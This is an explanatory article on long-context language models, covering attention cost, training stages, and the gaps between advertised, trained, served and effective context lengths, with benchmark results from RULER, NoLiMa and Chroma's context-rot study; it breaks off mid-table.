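# Long context in language models: training on long sequences, and advertised versus effective context length

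## Context windows, attention and the stages of training

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once, usually counting its own output. Text outside the window has no effect on the answer unless another program copies it back in.

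According to Google's *Long context*, a guide for software developers, earlier models could process only 8,000 tokens at a time, while many Gemini models now have context windows of 1 million tokens or more. Models often become unreliable on inputs well short of their window's limit, largely because of how they compute and how developers train them.

### Tokens and their scale

Common English words usually take one token each, and rarer words take several. In an example from *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), "Chuck" is one token, "Mangione" is two and "flugelhorn" is four. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. The count varies by language and model, so a document that just fits one model's window may overflow another's with the same advertised size. Reasoning models also produce hidden tokens before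 the visible answer, and those count as output.

At about three-quarters of a word per token, a 500-word page comes to about 670 tokens. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) puts *The Great Gatsby* at roughly 64,000 tokens and *War and Peace* at 753,000, so either would fit in a million-token window. Some software does not fit. Among the open-source code repositories measured in *Stratum* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026), Flask, a small Python web framework, has 270,000 tokens, while Django, a large one, has 6.2 million, several times more than a million-token window can hold.

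### How attention works

Most current language models are Transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for translation. Its central operation is attention, which lets the model draw on other tokens while it processes a given one. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and multiplies that vector by three matrices it has learned in training. The results are a query, a key and a value. As a rough gloss, the query encodes what would be useful at this position, the key encodes what kind of information a token carries, and the value is the information itself. (Nobody assigns these roles by hand. They are a way of describing what the arithmetic does.)

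For token *i*, the model takes the query *q<sub>i</sub>* and computes its dot product with the key *k<sub>j</sub>* of every token up to and including *i*. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when the vectors point the same way. The model divides each score by the square root of *d<sub>k</sub>*, the number of entries in a key. Vaswani and colleagues added this step because they suspected that long vectors would otherwise produce scores so large that training could hardly adjust the weights. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights:

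$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m=1}^{i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

The weights are positive and sum to one. Last, the model multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results, which gives the information passed to token *i*. The sum in the denominator stops at *i* because a mask gives every later token a weight of zero. Without the mask, a model in training could look up the token it is supposed to predict.

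If three tokens get attention scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their total gives weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding a fourth token that also scores 2 lowers the first token's weight to 40%, though the first token's score hasn't changed. Because the weights always sum to 100%, every token added to the window reduces the weights of the others, and tokens that resemble the needed evidence reduce them most.

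A real model runs this operation many times. Every layer has several attention heads, each with its own matrices, and the output of one layer is the input to the next. The 2017 model stacked six layers with eight heads in each, and today's models are much larger.

### What length costs

The first token in a sequence is scored against one key, the second against two, and the *n*th against *n*, for a total of *n*(*n* + 1)/2 scored pairs per head. That is about 34 million pairs at 8,192 tokens and about 8.6 billion at 131,072 tokens, so a sequence 16 times longer has about 256 times as many pairs.

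Training on one sequence of 131,072 tokens requires sixteen times as many attention scores as training on the same text split into sixteen separate sequences of 8,192 tokens. Computation in other parts of the network grows only in proportion to the amount of text, so total computation rises by less than sixteen times. Memory use also rises. Some designs avoid part of this extra computation. The carmaker Xpeng's Turing-20B-A2B, which Xpeng's Foundation Model Team (2026) presented in *TuringLLM*, uses full attention in four of its 24 layers. The other 20 use a form of attention that needs less computation, roughly in proportion to sequence length.

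Longer contexts also take more memory after training. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new query needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it. These do not change, so the server stores them in a key-value cache. Sehgal and colleagues give the cache's size per token as 2 × layers × key-value heads × entries per head × 2 bytes, where the first 2 covers keys plus values and the second is the number of bytes per entry. For a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), this comes to about 0.3 megabytes per token, compared with about four bytes for the same token as plain text. A conversation of 128,000 tokens occupies around 40 gigabytes of fast memory, and every user's conversation needs its own cache.

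The cache saves the model from recomputing old keys and values, but the model still has to attend to all of them for each new token. Belcak and colleagues found that serving three open-weight models with a 256,000-token window cost 3.6 to 7 times as much per generated token as with a 16,000-token window.

### Relative position

The attention formula ignores token order. If two earlier tokens swap places, each keeps the same weight, which would make "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" hard to tell apart. A Transformer therefore needs position information as well. Many current models use relative position, the distance in tokens between the current token and the one it attends to. RoPE (rotary position embedding), the usual method, rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions.

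An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, count how often each distance between two tokens occurs in a sequence. In a sequence of 2,048 tokens, 2,047 pairs are one token apart and only one pair is 2,047 tokens apart. Training on such sequences gives the model many examples of short distances, few of the longest, and none of any distance beyond 2,047.

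### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Developers arrange documents into sequences of fixed length, packing short documents together and splitting long ones, so a sequence seldom matches a single document. The model predicts each token from those before it, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right token more probable. Meta's Llama Team (2024) reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that its largest model was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens with a window of 8,000 tokens, or about twelve pages. According to *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), over 95% of pretraining tokens are in sequences of 8,192 tokens or fewer.

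The long-context stage comes late in pretraining. For Llama 3, it raised the window to 128,000 tokens. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) extended the window from 8,192 tokens to 32,768, then 65,536, 131,072 and finally 262,144, training on 50 to 63 billion tokens at each step. Whenever they doubled the sequence length, they halved the number of sequences in a batch, so that each update covered the same amount of text. Most of the text at these steps came from the mixture used just before. Long documents made up only part of the training text, which also included synthetic exercises such as putting the shuffled sections of a document back in order.

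Post-training then turns the pretrained model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions. Xu and colleagues trained first on example conversations, then on long-context examples, then by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check, and finally on judgments about which of two answers is better. The reinforcement learning and the preference training both improved scores on long inputs, although neither used long documents. So a model may learn some of what it needs for long inputs from short ones, and the length of the training sequences is probably not the only factor.

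### Four lengths that people confuse

A model can have at least four different context lengths. The advertised length is the window its developer states, and the trained length is the longest sequence used in its training. The product or server through which someone uses the model sets its own limit. The effective length is the longest input at which the model still scores above a specified threshold on a specified task.

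The stated context window, trained length and served limits of Llama 4 Scout, which Meta released in 2025, differ widely. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of the public documents, lists a stated window of 10 million tokens and a trained length of 256,000, about a fortieth of the stated window. Around the launch, Cloudflare limited the model to 131,000 tokens and Amazon Bedrock to 3.5 million. Xpeng's model has a smaller gap between trained and stated length. It was trained on up to 128,000 tokens, and its stated extension to 512,000 relies on rescaling the position information when the model runs.

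Providers often set lower context limits because the cache takes up memory, and a lower limit can make a model's results much worse. *Can Coding Agents Migrate to Post-Quantum Cryptography?* (2025) describes a test of an agent (a model that works in many steps with tools and keeps a growing record of them) on a software task. The model Qwen3.8 passed every check in 36 of 40 attempts with a 128,000-token window on the server, but in only 4 of 40 with a 32,000-token window and identical parameters. With the smaller window, 21 attempts stopped on context-size errors because the growing record had left too little room for the next response. This is one model in one setup, and the drop would surely be smaller on tasks with a shorter record.

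Effective length is the hardest of the four to define. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) defines it as the point, often well below the hard limit, where reasoning gets worse than is acceptable, but what is acceptable depends on the task and on who is judging. An and colleagues hid four six-digit numbers in a text and lengthened it until their models could no longer return at least two. Requiring all four would presumably have given shorter lengths for the same models. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, instead use a fixed score across thirteen tasks, which gives Llama 3.1 70B an effective length of 64,000 tokens, half its 128,000-token window. *Needle Threading* (2024) gives each model a separate figure for every task, and most of the models it covers fell far short of their advertised limits.

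An invented model makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose a company pretrains a model called Heron mostly on sequences of 8,192 tokens and ends the long-context stage at 256,000. It then rescales the position information and advertises 1 million. A cloud provider rents out Heron with a limit of 128,000 tokens, answer included. On the company's own servers, which accept the full million, testers ask Heron to do two things with bundles of contracts, and record how often it succeeds:

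| Input length (tokens) | Find one named clause | Add up ten scattered payments |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 93% |
| 32,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 64,000 | 98% | 72% |
| 128,000 | 96% | 55% |
| 256,000 | 91% | 38% |
| 512,000 | 74% | 20% |

With a pass mark of 80%, Heron's effective length is 256,000 tokens for finding a clause and 32,000 for adding up payments. At 70%, the figures double to 512,000 and 64,000, and the first exceeds the trained length. The definition allows this, since a model may cope with distances that never came up in training. At 95%, the figure for finding a clause drops to 128,000, and the payments task has no effective length in the table because Heron misses the mark even at 8,000 tokens. That failure has more to do with Heron's arithmetic than with the length of the input.

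Suppose a lawyer wants Heron to read a 150,000-token file of contracts. The cloud provider would reject the file, even though Heron's advertised window is more than six times as large and its trained length is also larger. The company's own server would accept it, and Heron would find a named clause more than nine times in ten. If the lawyer asked for the total of the ten payments, Heron would be wrong about half the time or more.

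## What a stated context window promises

In the Heron example, the lawyer could learn little from the advertised million tokens except whether the company's server would take the file. Real developers promise about the same. Anthropic writes in a help article that its API (the interface through which other software calls a model) "can ingest" 1 million tokens with some Claude models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) lists a window "of up to 1M" tokens. These statements mean that the service will accept a request that long and that the model can draw on any part of it. Neither company guarantees accuracy at that length. Nor do OpenAI, Meta or the startup Subquadratic in their product documents, although some of them publish test scores.

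Leading models now usually have a stated context window of about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists 1 million for all four current Claude models, including the cheapest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for GPT-6 Astra, which came before the current GPT-6.2 Astra. For Google's Gemini 4 models, AI Toolbox (2026), a company that sells browser extensions for chatbots, reports 1,048,576. A few developers state far larger windows, but the evidence for their claims is thinner.

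### What uses up the room

The last column below shows how much of each window is left for input if the reply uses its full output limit (for Gemini, the default limit).

| Model | Stated window | Reply limit | Left for input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | 128,000 | 922,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | 128,000 | 872,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,048,576 | 65,536 | 983,040 |

OpenAI enforces the split between input and reply with a separate cap of 922,000 input tokens, so asking for a one-word answer frees no extra room. The reply took a much larger share of OpenAI's earlier windows. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding* describes a model with a 400,000-token window and a 128,000-token reply limit. That leaves 272,000 tokens for input, so the largest document the model can take is almost a third smaller than "400K" suggests.

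Anthropic's *Context windows* describes a different way of handling the limit. Recent Claude models accept a request even when the input plus the requested reply length exceeds the window. The model then writes until it runs out of space, and the response includes a code that explains why it stopped. With a window of one million tokens, a 990,000-token prompt would be accepted and leave 10,000 tokens for everything the model writes. Older Claude models rejected such requests at the start, which was less convenient but made the problem harder to miss.

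Hidden reasoning also takes up space in the context window. Anthropic's API drops the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, so it doesn't accumulate. But when the model uses tools during a turn, the software must send the reasoning back with each tool result, and that reasoning counts toward the window until the turn ends.

The input also includes text that the user never typed. Most applications put a system prompt (standing instructions) ahead of the conversation, and those that let the model use tools also send a description of each tool. Anthropic offers a search tool that loads these descriptions only when the model needs them, which suggests that they take up a lot of room in practice. Large files can hit other limits before the token limit. Anthropic allows at most 600 images or PDF pages per request, and warns that a big upload may exceed the request's size limit first.

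The amount of text that fits in a million tokens varies. Barolo (2026) notes in *From Tokens to Agents* that languages other than English need more tokens for the same content. According to the software company Morph's *Claude Context Window Size (2026)* (2026), a million-token window also holds less text on newer Claude models than on older ones. Developers' conversions are inconsistent too. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, or 400 tokens a page, while Google, on its help page for the Gemini app, equates a million with 1,500 pages, or 667 a page. Google also equates a million tokens with 30,000 lines of code on that help page, but with 50,000 in its guide for developers.

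### Prices that rise with length

Some developers charge extra for long inputs. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens, but once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by half. The higher rates apply to the full request, so the input cost is $2.72 for a prompt of 272,000 tokens and $5.46 for one of 273,000. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* lists a similar increase for Gemini 3 Pro, from $2 to $4 per million input tokens, with the threshold at 200,000 tokens.

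Anthropic used to have such a step. The programmer Simon Willison's *20 posts tagged “long-context”* records that in August 2025 Anthropic charged twice as much per input token for Claude Sonnet 4 prompts above 200,000 tokens, and that in March 2026 it made the full million-token window available at the standard price for two newer models. A surcharge leaves the window the same size but changes how much of it people can afford to use, especially in software that sends the same long text repeatedly.

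### From a stated window to a stack of pages

Suppose a law firm builds an application on GPT-6 Astra. The system prompt takes 4,000 tokens, the tool descriptions take 18,000, and a user's conversation so far takes 50,000, for a total overhead of 72,000 tokens. These token counts are invented for the example, but the limits and the price threshold are OpenAI's. The page counts assume 500 words to a page and use OpenAI's rule of thumb of 75 English words per 100 tokens.

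| Step | Tokens | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Stated window | 1,050,000 | 1,575 |
| Input limit | 922,000 | 1,383 |
| Input limit minus overhead | 850,000 | 1,275 |
| Price threshold minus overhead | 200,000 | 300 |

The user can add up to about 1,275 pages. To avoid the surcharge, the firm would have to stop at 300, less than a fifth of what the stated window suggests. Filling the input to its limit would cost $18.44 per request, excluding output. If the contracts were in a language that needs one and a half times as many tokens, the 300 pages would shrink to 200. The number of words per token is uncertain even for English. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives 60 to 80 words per 100 tokens for Gemini, so 850,000 tokens would hold 1,020 to 1,360 pages.

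### Apps and servers with lower limits

The law firm at least gets the full window that OpenAI states. Some services allow a smaller window than the model's developer does. Claude Opus 4.8 has a million-token window on Anthropic's own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, but only 200,000 tokens on Microsoft Foundry. Documentation can also be wrong. In the Google developer forum post *Gemini-robotics-er-1.6-preview input token limit doesn't match documentation*, a developer reported that the documented input limit was 1,048,576 tokens, but the API rejected anything above 131,072.

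A limit is harder to notice when the software gives no error message. In January 2025, Willison ran a version of Qwen2.5 with a stated million-token window on his own computer and gave it about 63,000 tokens of code to describe. The answer seemed to cover only the last file. Ollama, the program running the model, had a default limit of 2,048 tokens and had cut off the rest of the code without warning. Raising the limit to 80,000 used up the computer's memory.

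In consumer apps, the window depends on the subscription. Google's help page lists 32,000 tokens for people who use Gemini without a paid plan, 128,000 on the cheapest paid plan and 1 million on the two higher ones. Deep Think mode has a window of 192,000 tokens, even on the most expensive plan. Google says limits may change without notice, for instance when demand is high.

In June 2026, some paying Gemini users complained that they weren't getting the advertised million-token context window. Simons (2026), in *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to*, an Android Authority article, quoted an X user who said that the app could take in a huge file with the first message. After that, the user said, the chat's memory fell to around 16,000 tokens, or 25 to 30 messages, and the model forgot earlier instructions and code. Reddit users had raised the same issue the month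 before. Simons asked Google about the discrepancy, but the article includes no reply.

This is weak evidence for the 16,000 figure, which is one user's estimate and would be half of what free users get. It is more plausible that something was going wrong. An app can drop the oldest messages to save memory and computation, and Anthropic notes that chat interfaces can work on a "first in, first out" basis. The model could also have had all the text and used it badly, which would look much the same to a user. Some Reddit users said that AI Studio, Google's site for developers, did provide the full window. If they were right, the app is more likely to be the cause, though nobody in the article ran the same conversation through both.

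### What developers offer as proof

Google comes closest to a claim about accuracy. In its guide to long context, it advertises the million-token window of Gemini models with "near-perfect retrieval (>99%)". It later explains that the figure comes from the simplest kind of needle test, which hides one short fact in a long text and asks the model for it. Google writes that when there are several facts to find, "the model does not perform with the same accuracy", and results vary widely with the context. To find 100 facts at 99% accuracy, a developer would probably need to send 100 requests.

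That workaround is expensive. AI Toolbox lists Gemini 4 Neon at $3 per million input tokens, so sending a million-token file 100 times costs about $300, although reusing a stored copy of the file would reduce the cost. The workaround can also miss facts. If each request succeeds 99% of the time and the failures are independent, the chance of finding all 100 facts is about 37%.

Google still recommends putting everything into the window as the default first approach. Anthropic is more cautious and tells developers that "more context isn't automatically better". Its documentation has the bluntest warning from any large developer, "As token count grows, accuracy and recall degrade". It calls this degradation context rot. The same passage cites state-of-the-art results on two retrieval tests, MRCR and GraphWalks, but a top ranking doesn't mean that a model gets most answers right. Anthropic's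 most specific statement about behaviour at length is that it designed Claude to keep choosing the right tool with more than 100,000 tokens of other text in the conversation, around a tenth of the million-token window.

Developers' scores can also depend heavily on how they ask the question. When Anthropic tested Claude 2.1 in 2023, the model often failed to answer from a single sentence in its 200,000-token window. Adding one line to the end of the prompt, which began the model's answer with a phrase about the most relevant sentence, raised the score from 27% to 98%. Results can also depend on the software that runs the model. Willison reports that Alibaba's Qwen team recommended its own modified version of that software when it released Qwen2.5-1M. People could use the older version, but "accuracy degradation may occur for sequences exceeding 262,144 tokens", about a quarter of the stated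 window.

### Windows longer than the training sequences

Llama 4 Scout has the largest gap between stated and trained context length of any model here. Meta's April 2025 launch announcement, *The Llama 4 Herd*, gives a context window of 10 million tokens, but a length of 256,000 tokens for both pre-training and post-training. Meta's current product page, *Llama 4*, still gives the 10 million figure.

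Meta supports the larger number with the model's design and two tests. Some of Scout's attention layers use no position information, so they can't get the distance between tokens wrong, and Meta also rescales attention when the model runs. One test was a needle test, and the other measured how well Scout predicted 10 million tokens of code. This second test added up a penalty for each token, which was larger the less probability Scout had given that token.

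Neither test shows that Scout can work with 10 million tokens. Finding one planted fact is the easiest long-context task, as Google's caveat about multiple facts suggests. The code test is probably weaker evidence, because the text just before a token is usually the best guide to it. A model that ignored everything more than 256,000 tokens back might score nearly as well. To show that the distant text helped, Meta would have had to compare Scout's predictions with and without it.

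Subquadratic makes a stronger claim for SubQ Savant, which it released on 2 December 2026 with a window of 4 million tokens. In *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026), the company says it trained the model directly on sequences of several million tokens. If so, Savant, unlike Scout, doesn't depend on extending short-sequence training. Such training would take an extremely large amount of computation with ordinary attention, so Savant attends only to selected earlier tokens. The company calculates that this takes 575 times less computation per attention layer than ordinary attention at 4 million tokens.

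The scores are also the vendor's own. Savant gets 92.6% on RULER's thirteen tasks at the full 4 million tokens. Meta's announcement gave no comparable score for Scout at 10 million. On LongBench V2, a test of understanding and reasoning, Savant gets 68% on inputs between 8,000 and 2 million tokens, so that score covers at most half the window. On AA-LCR, which tests reasoning across several documents, it gets 84.5%, against 84.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 81.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5, whose window is a quarter the size. The larger window evidently helps little on a test whose inputs fit in smaller ones. It should matter more on inputs that the other models can't accept, but the RULER score is the only accuracy figure that Subquadratic gives for the full length.

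## Tests of finished models at set lengths

Subquadratic published a score for SubQ Savant on RULER, a constructed test in which a program writes the input. The tester can pick any length, knows the right answer in advance and can ask the same question at 4,000 tokens and at 128,000. This is hard to do with real documents, because a longer contract also has different clauses. However, the tasks are artificial, and several get harder as the text grows for reasons that have little to do with how well a model handles length.

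### Finding one planted fact

The needle test is the simplest of these. Testers usually repeat it with the planted sentence at different depths and the text cut to different lengths, which gives a grid showing where the model fails. Greg Kamradt's 2023 version used essays by the investor Paul Graham as the long text and a sentence about San Francisco as the needle.

RULER includes a needle test too. Its needle reads "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345", and the question asks for the special magic number for long-context. Since the question repeats most of the needle, a model can find the answer by matching words, with little need to understand the needle or the essays around it. Most of the 17 models that Hsieh and colleagues tested were nearly perfect on this kind of test, but almost all of them got much worse on RULER's harder tasks as the input grew.

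*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) gives three reasons to distrust a pass on a needle test. The evidence is only as long and complex as one sentence, the needle stands out because it is unrelated to the text around it, and the task is too artificial to be a good guide to real work. A failure is more informative, because a model that can't find one planted sentence is unlikely to find ten scattered payments and add them up. But a failure can also be misleading, because one extra line in the prompt can turn it into a pass, as it did for Claude 2.1.

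The test gets harder when the surrounding text looks like the needle. In *Needle Threading*, models had to return the value for one key from a long list of key-value pairs. For most models, accuracy fell as the list grew, and in the longest lists it dipped for keys near the middle, but GPT-4o and Jamba-1.5 Large made no mistakes. When models had to fetch several values, accuracy depended much more on the length of the list than on the values' positions or number.

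### RULER and its pass mark

RULER's thirteen tasks fall into four groups:

- Retrieval tasks are needle tests with complications, such as several needles of which only one is wanted, or several numbers filed under the same key.
- Tracing tasks scatter statements like "X1 = 12345", "X2 = X1" and "X3 = X2" through the text and ask for every variable that holds 12345.
- Aggregation tasks give a long list of words and ask for the most common ones.
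- Question-answering tasks take questions from existing collections and bury the paragraph with the answer among other paragraphs from the same collection.

Hsieh and colleagues generated 500 examples of each task at each of six lengths, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, and averaged the scores over all thirteen tasks. They set the pass mark at 85.6%, the score that Llama 2 7B, a small model with a 4,000-token window, got at 4,000 tokens. A model's effective length is the longest of the six lengths at which it beats that score. The table shows some of their results.

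| Model | Claimed window | 4K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1M | 96.7 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 94.4 | over 128K |
| GPT-4 | 128K | 96.6 | 93.2 | 87.0 | 81.2 | 64K |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128K | 96.5 | 94.8 | 88.4 | 66.6 | 64K |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128K | 95.5 | 87.4 | 84.7 | 77.0 | 32K |
| Qwen2 72B | 128K | 96.9 | 94.1 | 79.8 | 53.7 | 32K |
| LWM 7B | 1M | 82.3 | 69.1 | 68.1 | 65.0 | under 4K |

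Llama 3.1 70B scores above 94% up to 32,000 tokens, passes at 64,000 with 88.4%, and fails badly at 128,000. Its effective length is therefore 64,000 tokens, against a trained length of 128,000. Nobody tested lengths between those two, so the score could fall below the passing threshold anywhere in that range. A straight line between the two scores would put that point at about 72,000 tokens.

Effective length depends heavily on the pass mark. With a mark of 80%, the 8B model would have the same effective length as the 70B model, 64,000 tokens, and with a mark of 90%, the 70B model would drop to 32,000. A single effective length also doesn't show that the 70B model, which is ahead at every length up to 64,000 tokens, scores ten points below the 8B model at the full 128,000. LWM, which its developers trained on sequences of up to a million tokens, declines more gently than most models but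 has no effective length in the table because it scores below the pass mark even at the shortest length.

An and colleagues conclude from RULER that the effective length of most open models is less than half their trained length. But RULER's table lists advertised windows, which can differ from trained lengths. Twelve of its fifteen open models fall below half their advertised window, and the other three, including Llama 3.1 70B, reach exactly half. Because each tested length is double the one before, the effective length of those three could be anywhere from half to nearly all of the window. Alibaba, for example, trained Qwen2 72B on sequences of only 32,000 tokens and relied on rescaling for longer ones, so its effective length of 32,000 equals its trained length. The conclusion is therefore safest as a claim about advertised windows. It also holds for trained length in the two Llama 3.1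 models, with the 8B model at a quarter and the 70B model at about half.

An average over thirteen tasks doesn't tell a reader how a model fails. For that, Hsieh and colleagues took a closer look at Yi-34B, an open model with a stated window of 200,000 tokens:

- With the whole text made of misleading needles, its score at 256,000 tokens dropped by about 40 points.
- Asking for eight items instead of one cost about 15 points.
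- On one of the word-counting tasks at 128,000 tokens, over 80% of its output was a string copied from the worked example at the start of the prompt, which it never did on short inputs.
- On the question-answering tasks, it ended up close to the score it got with no documents at all, and sometimes gave the same answers.

The last two failures are easy to miss because the model still replies fluently, even though its reply no longer depends on most of the text.

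### Where the evidence sits

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) had already tested how accuracy changes with the position of the answer, which RULER doesn't report. It used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with the Wikipedia paragraph that answers it. It combined that paragraph with the passages that a search system rated most relevant among those without the answer, for a total of 10, 20 or 30 short passages. It then varied the paragraph's position from first to last and measured how often the model got the question right.

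Most models did best when the answer came at the very start or the very end, and worst when it was in the middle. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, accuracy could vary by more than 20 points depending on the answer's position. It answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when given only the passage containing the answer, and 56.1% from memory, with no passages. Given 20 or 30 passages with the answer in the worst positions, it did worse than with no passages.

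Liu and colleagues then tested retrieval without natural language. They gave the models lists of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and asked which identifier was paired with a given one. Claude 1.3 was almost perfect, but several other models still failed to retrieve some pairs from the middle of the list. Putting the question both before and after the list nearly eliminated these failures, but it helped little with questions about documents. When an input fit in the context windows of two versions of the same model, the version with the longer window did no better.

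These inputs were only a few thousand tokens long, and the models are now three years old. Later tests found the weak spot in other places or not at all. An and colleagues tested 13 open models and found most failures when the needle was in the first third of the text and the question came at the end. Llama 3.1 got much worse when more than about 90,000 tokens separated the two. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) covered 18 models and found no notable difference between the eleven needle positions it tried. So the dip in the middle is a real result for particular models and tasks, but it is probably not a fixed property of all language models.

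### Questions that share no words with the answer

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) keeps the needle test but removes almost all the words shared by the hidden sentence and the question. In one example, the model reads that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum and is asked which character has been to Helsinki. To answer, it has to know that Kiasma is in Helsinki and make that connection either while reading the sentence or by going back to it afterwards.

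NoLiMa defines effective length as the longest input at which a model keeps at least 85% of its own score on short inputs, so a model that scores 60% on short inputs passes at 51%. This measures how much a model's score drops as the text grows, whereas RULER requires the same 85.6% score of every model.

Of the 13 models Modarressi and colleagues tested, 11 scored less than half as well at 32,000 tokens as they did on short inputs. GPT-4.1, with a window of about a million tokens, had an effective length of around 16,000, or less than 2% of the window. The models held up much better at the same lengths when the questions shared words with the text they had to find. This supports the suspicion that ordinary needle tests mostly measure word matching.

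Chroma reasonably objects that NoLiMa tests knowledge as well as retrieval. By its count, 72.4% of the benchmark's question-needle pairs need outside knowledge, such as the fact that the Kiasma museum is in Helsinki. But a model has the same knowledge at 32,000 tokens as at 1,000, so if it answers correctly in the short text and wrongly in the long one, missing knowledge can't be the entire explanation.

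The contrast shows up within single models. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports scores for two small open models on NoLiMa and on a question-answering task of the kind RULER uses:

| Model and test | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | Share of the 4K score left at 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, question answering | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 | 89% |
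| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 | 47% |
| Qwen3-4B, question answering | 85.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 | 13% |

Both models appear to handle 32,000 tokens comfortably in the question-answering tests, but Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score falls from 36.7 at 4,000 tokens to 17.2 at 32,000. The paper's own method, which adjusts position information to suit the question while the model runs, raises those scores to 56.5 and 29.1. These are large gains, but the model still loses about half its score between the two lengths. Both models are small, and larger ones may well lose less.

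### Chroma's report on context rot

Most of these tests change something besides length as the text gets longer. Chroma, which makes database software for finding relevant passages, tried to keep the task the same. It wrote eight different needles for one question, "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", and ranked them by how close they were in meaning to the question. It then placed each needle in text that did not otherwise contain the answer, at eight lengths and eleven positions. The experiments took 194,480 calls to 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Qwen3 models.

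On short inputs, the better models found even the needles whose wording was far from the question. As the text grew, accuracy fell for all needles, and it fell faster for those. Each needle and question stayed the same throughout and only the unrelated text increased, so this is good evidence that length itself hurts, at least for questions that don't echo the answer. Unlike NoLiMa, the test doesn't depend on outside facts. (Adding sentences that resembled the needle without answering the question made things worse again.)

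Chroma also shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text. All 18 models did better on the shuffled version, though one might expect a stray sentence to stand out more in a well-ordered essay. Chroma has no explanation for this.

Its test closest to everyday use had 306 questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant. Each model answered them twice, once with the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better on the short version. Hidden reasoning raised both scores but didn't close the gap. The gap was widest for the Claude models, partly because they declined to answer when unsure. Asked how many days separated a gardening workshop from the planting of some tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't contain the dates, but it did, and the answer was six days. The scoring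 counts that reply as a failure, although a user may prefer it to a confident wrong answer. The GPT models gave confident wrong answers more often in the needle tests.

This comparison measures more than the effect of length. With 300 tokens the model only has to reason, while with 113,000 it must first find the relevant parts of a history that may contain similar events. The longer task is still realistic, because an assistant with a long memory has to do both.

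In the last experiment, the models copied a text that repeated one word up to 10,000 times and contained one different word. All of them copied less accurately as the text got longer. Some Gemini models began to insert words that weren't in the text after 500 to 750 words. Claude Opus 4 refused 2.89% of the attempts, in one case giving a possible copyright test as the reason. Because the output grows with the input, the errors could just as easily come from the length of either.

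Chroma benefits if developers send models short, selected passages, because its product selects them. But it has published the code, and its results agree with those of Modarressi and colleagues, who used a different approach.

### Counting identical requests and walking through graphs

Developers now mostly quote two other tests, MRCR and GraphWalks. In MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), the input is a long invented conversation in which a user asks for many short pieces of writing, and some of the requests are identical. At the end, the model must reproduce one particular answer, such as the sixth riddle about cars, beginning its reply with a given string of random characters. If the string is missing, the score is zero. Otherwise a program scores the reply from 0 to 1 by how closely it matches the correct answer.

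The model has to track the order of the riddles as well as match words, because every riddle about cars fits the question equally well. If it copies one of eight matching riddles at random, it gets the right one 12.5% of the time and some partial credit for the others, which may share phrases with the right one.

In GraphWalks, the model gets a list of links between nodes named with random strings and has to explore the network outwards from a starting node. Suppose the list reads "B leads to C", then "A leads to B", and the question is which node is two steps from A. The model learns that B matters only from the second line, so it has to go back to the first. With thousands of links, each further step means another search through the list, and one missed link can make every later step wrong. Chroma points out that a longer input is also a bigger network, so a falling score could come from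 the length, the harder puzzle, or both.

In *HELM Long Context*, Mai and Attia (2025) tested models from Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Writer on MRCR and four other tasks, because the developers' own results couldn't be compared. Google had used an internal version of MRCR that outsiders couldn't get, and Meta hadn't said which needle test it used for Llama 4. Mai and Attia capped inputs at 128,000 words (about 170,000 tokens), a length every model could accept, and used 100 examples per task. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

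| Task | GPT-4.1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
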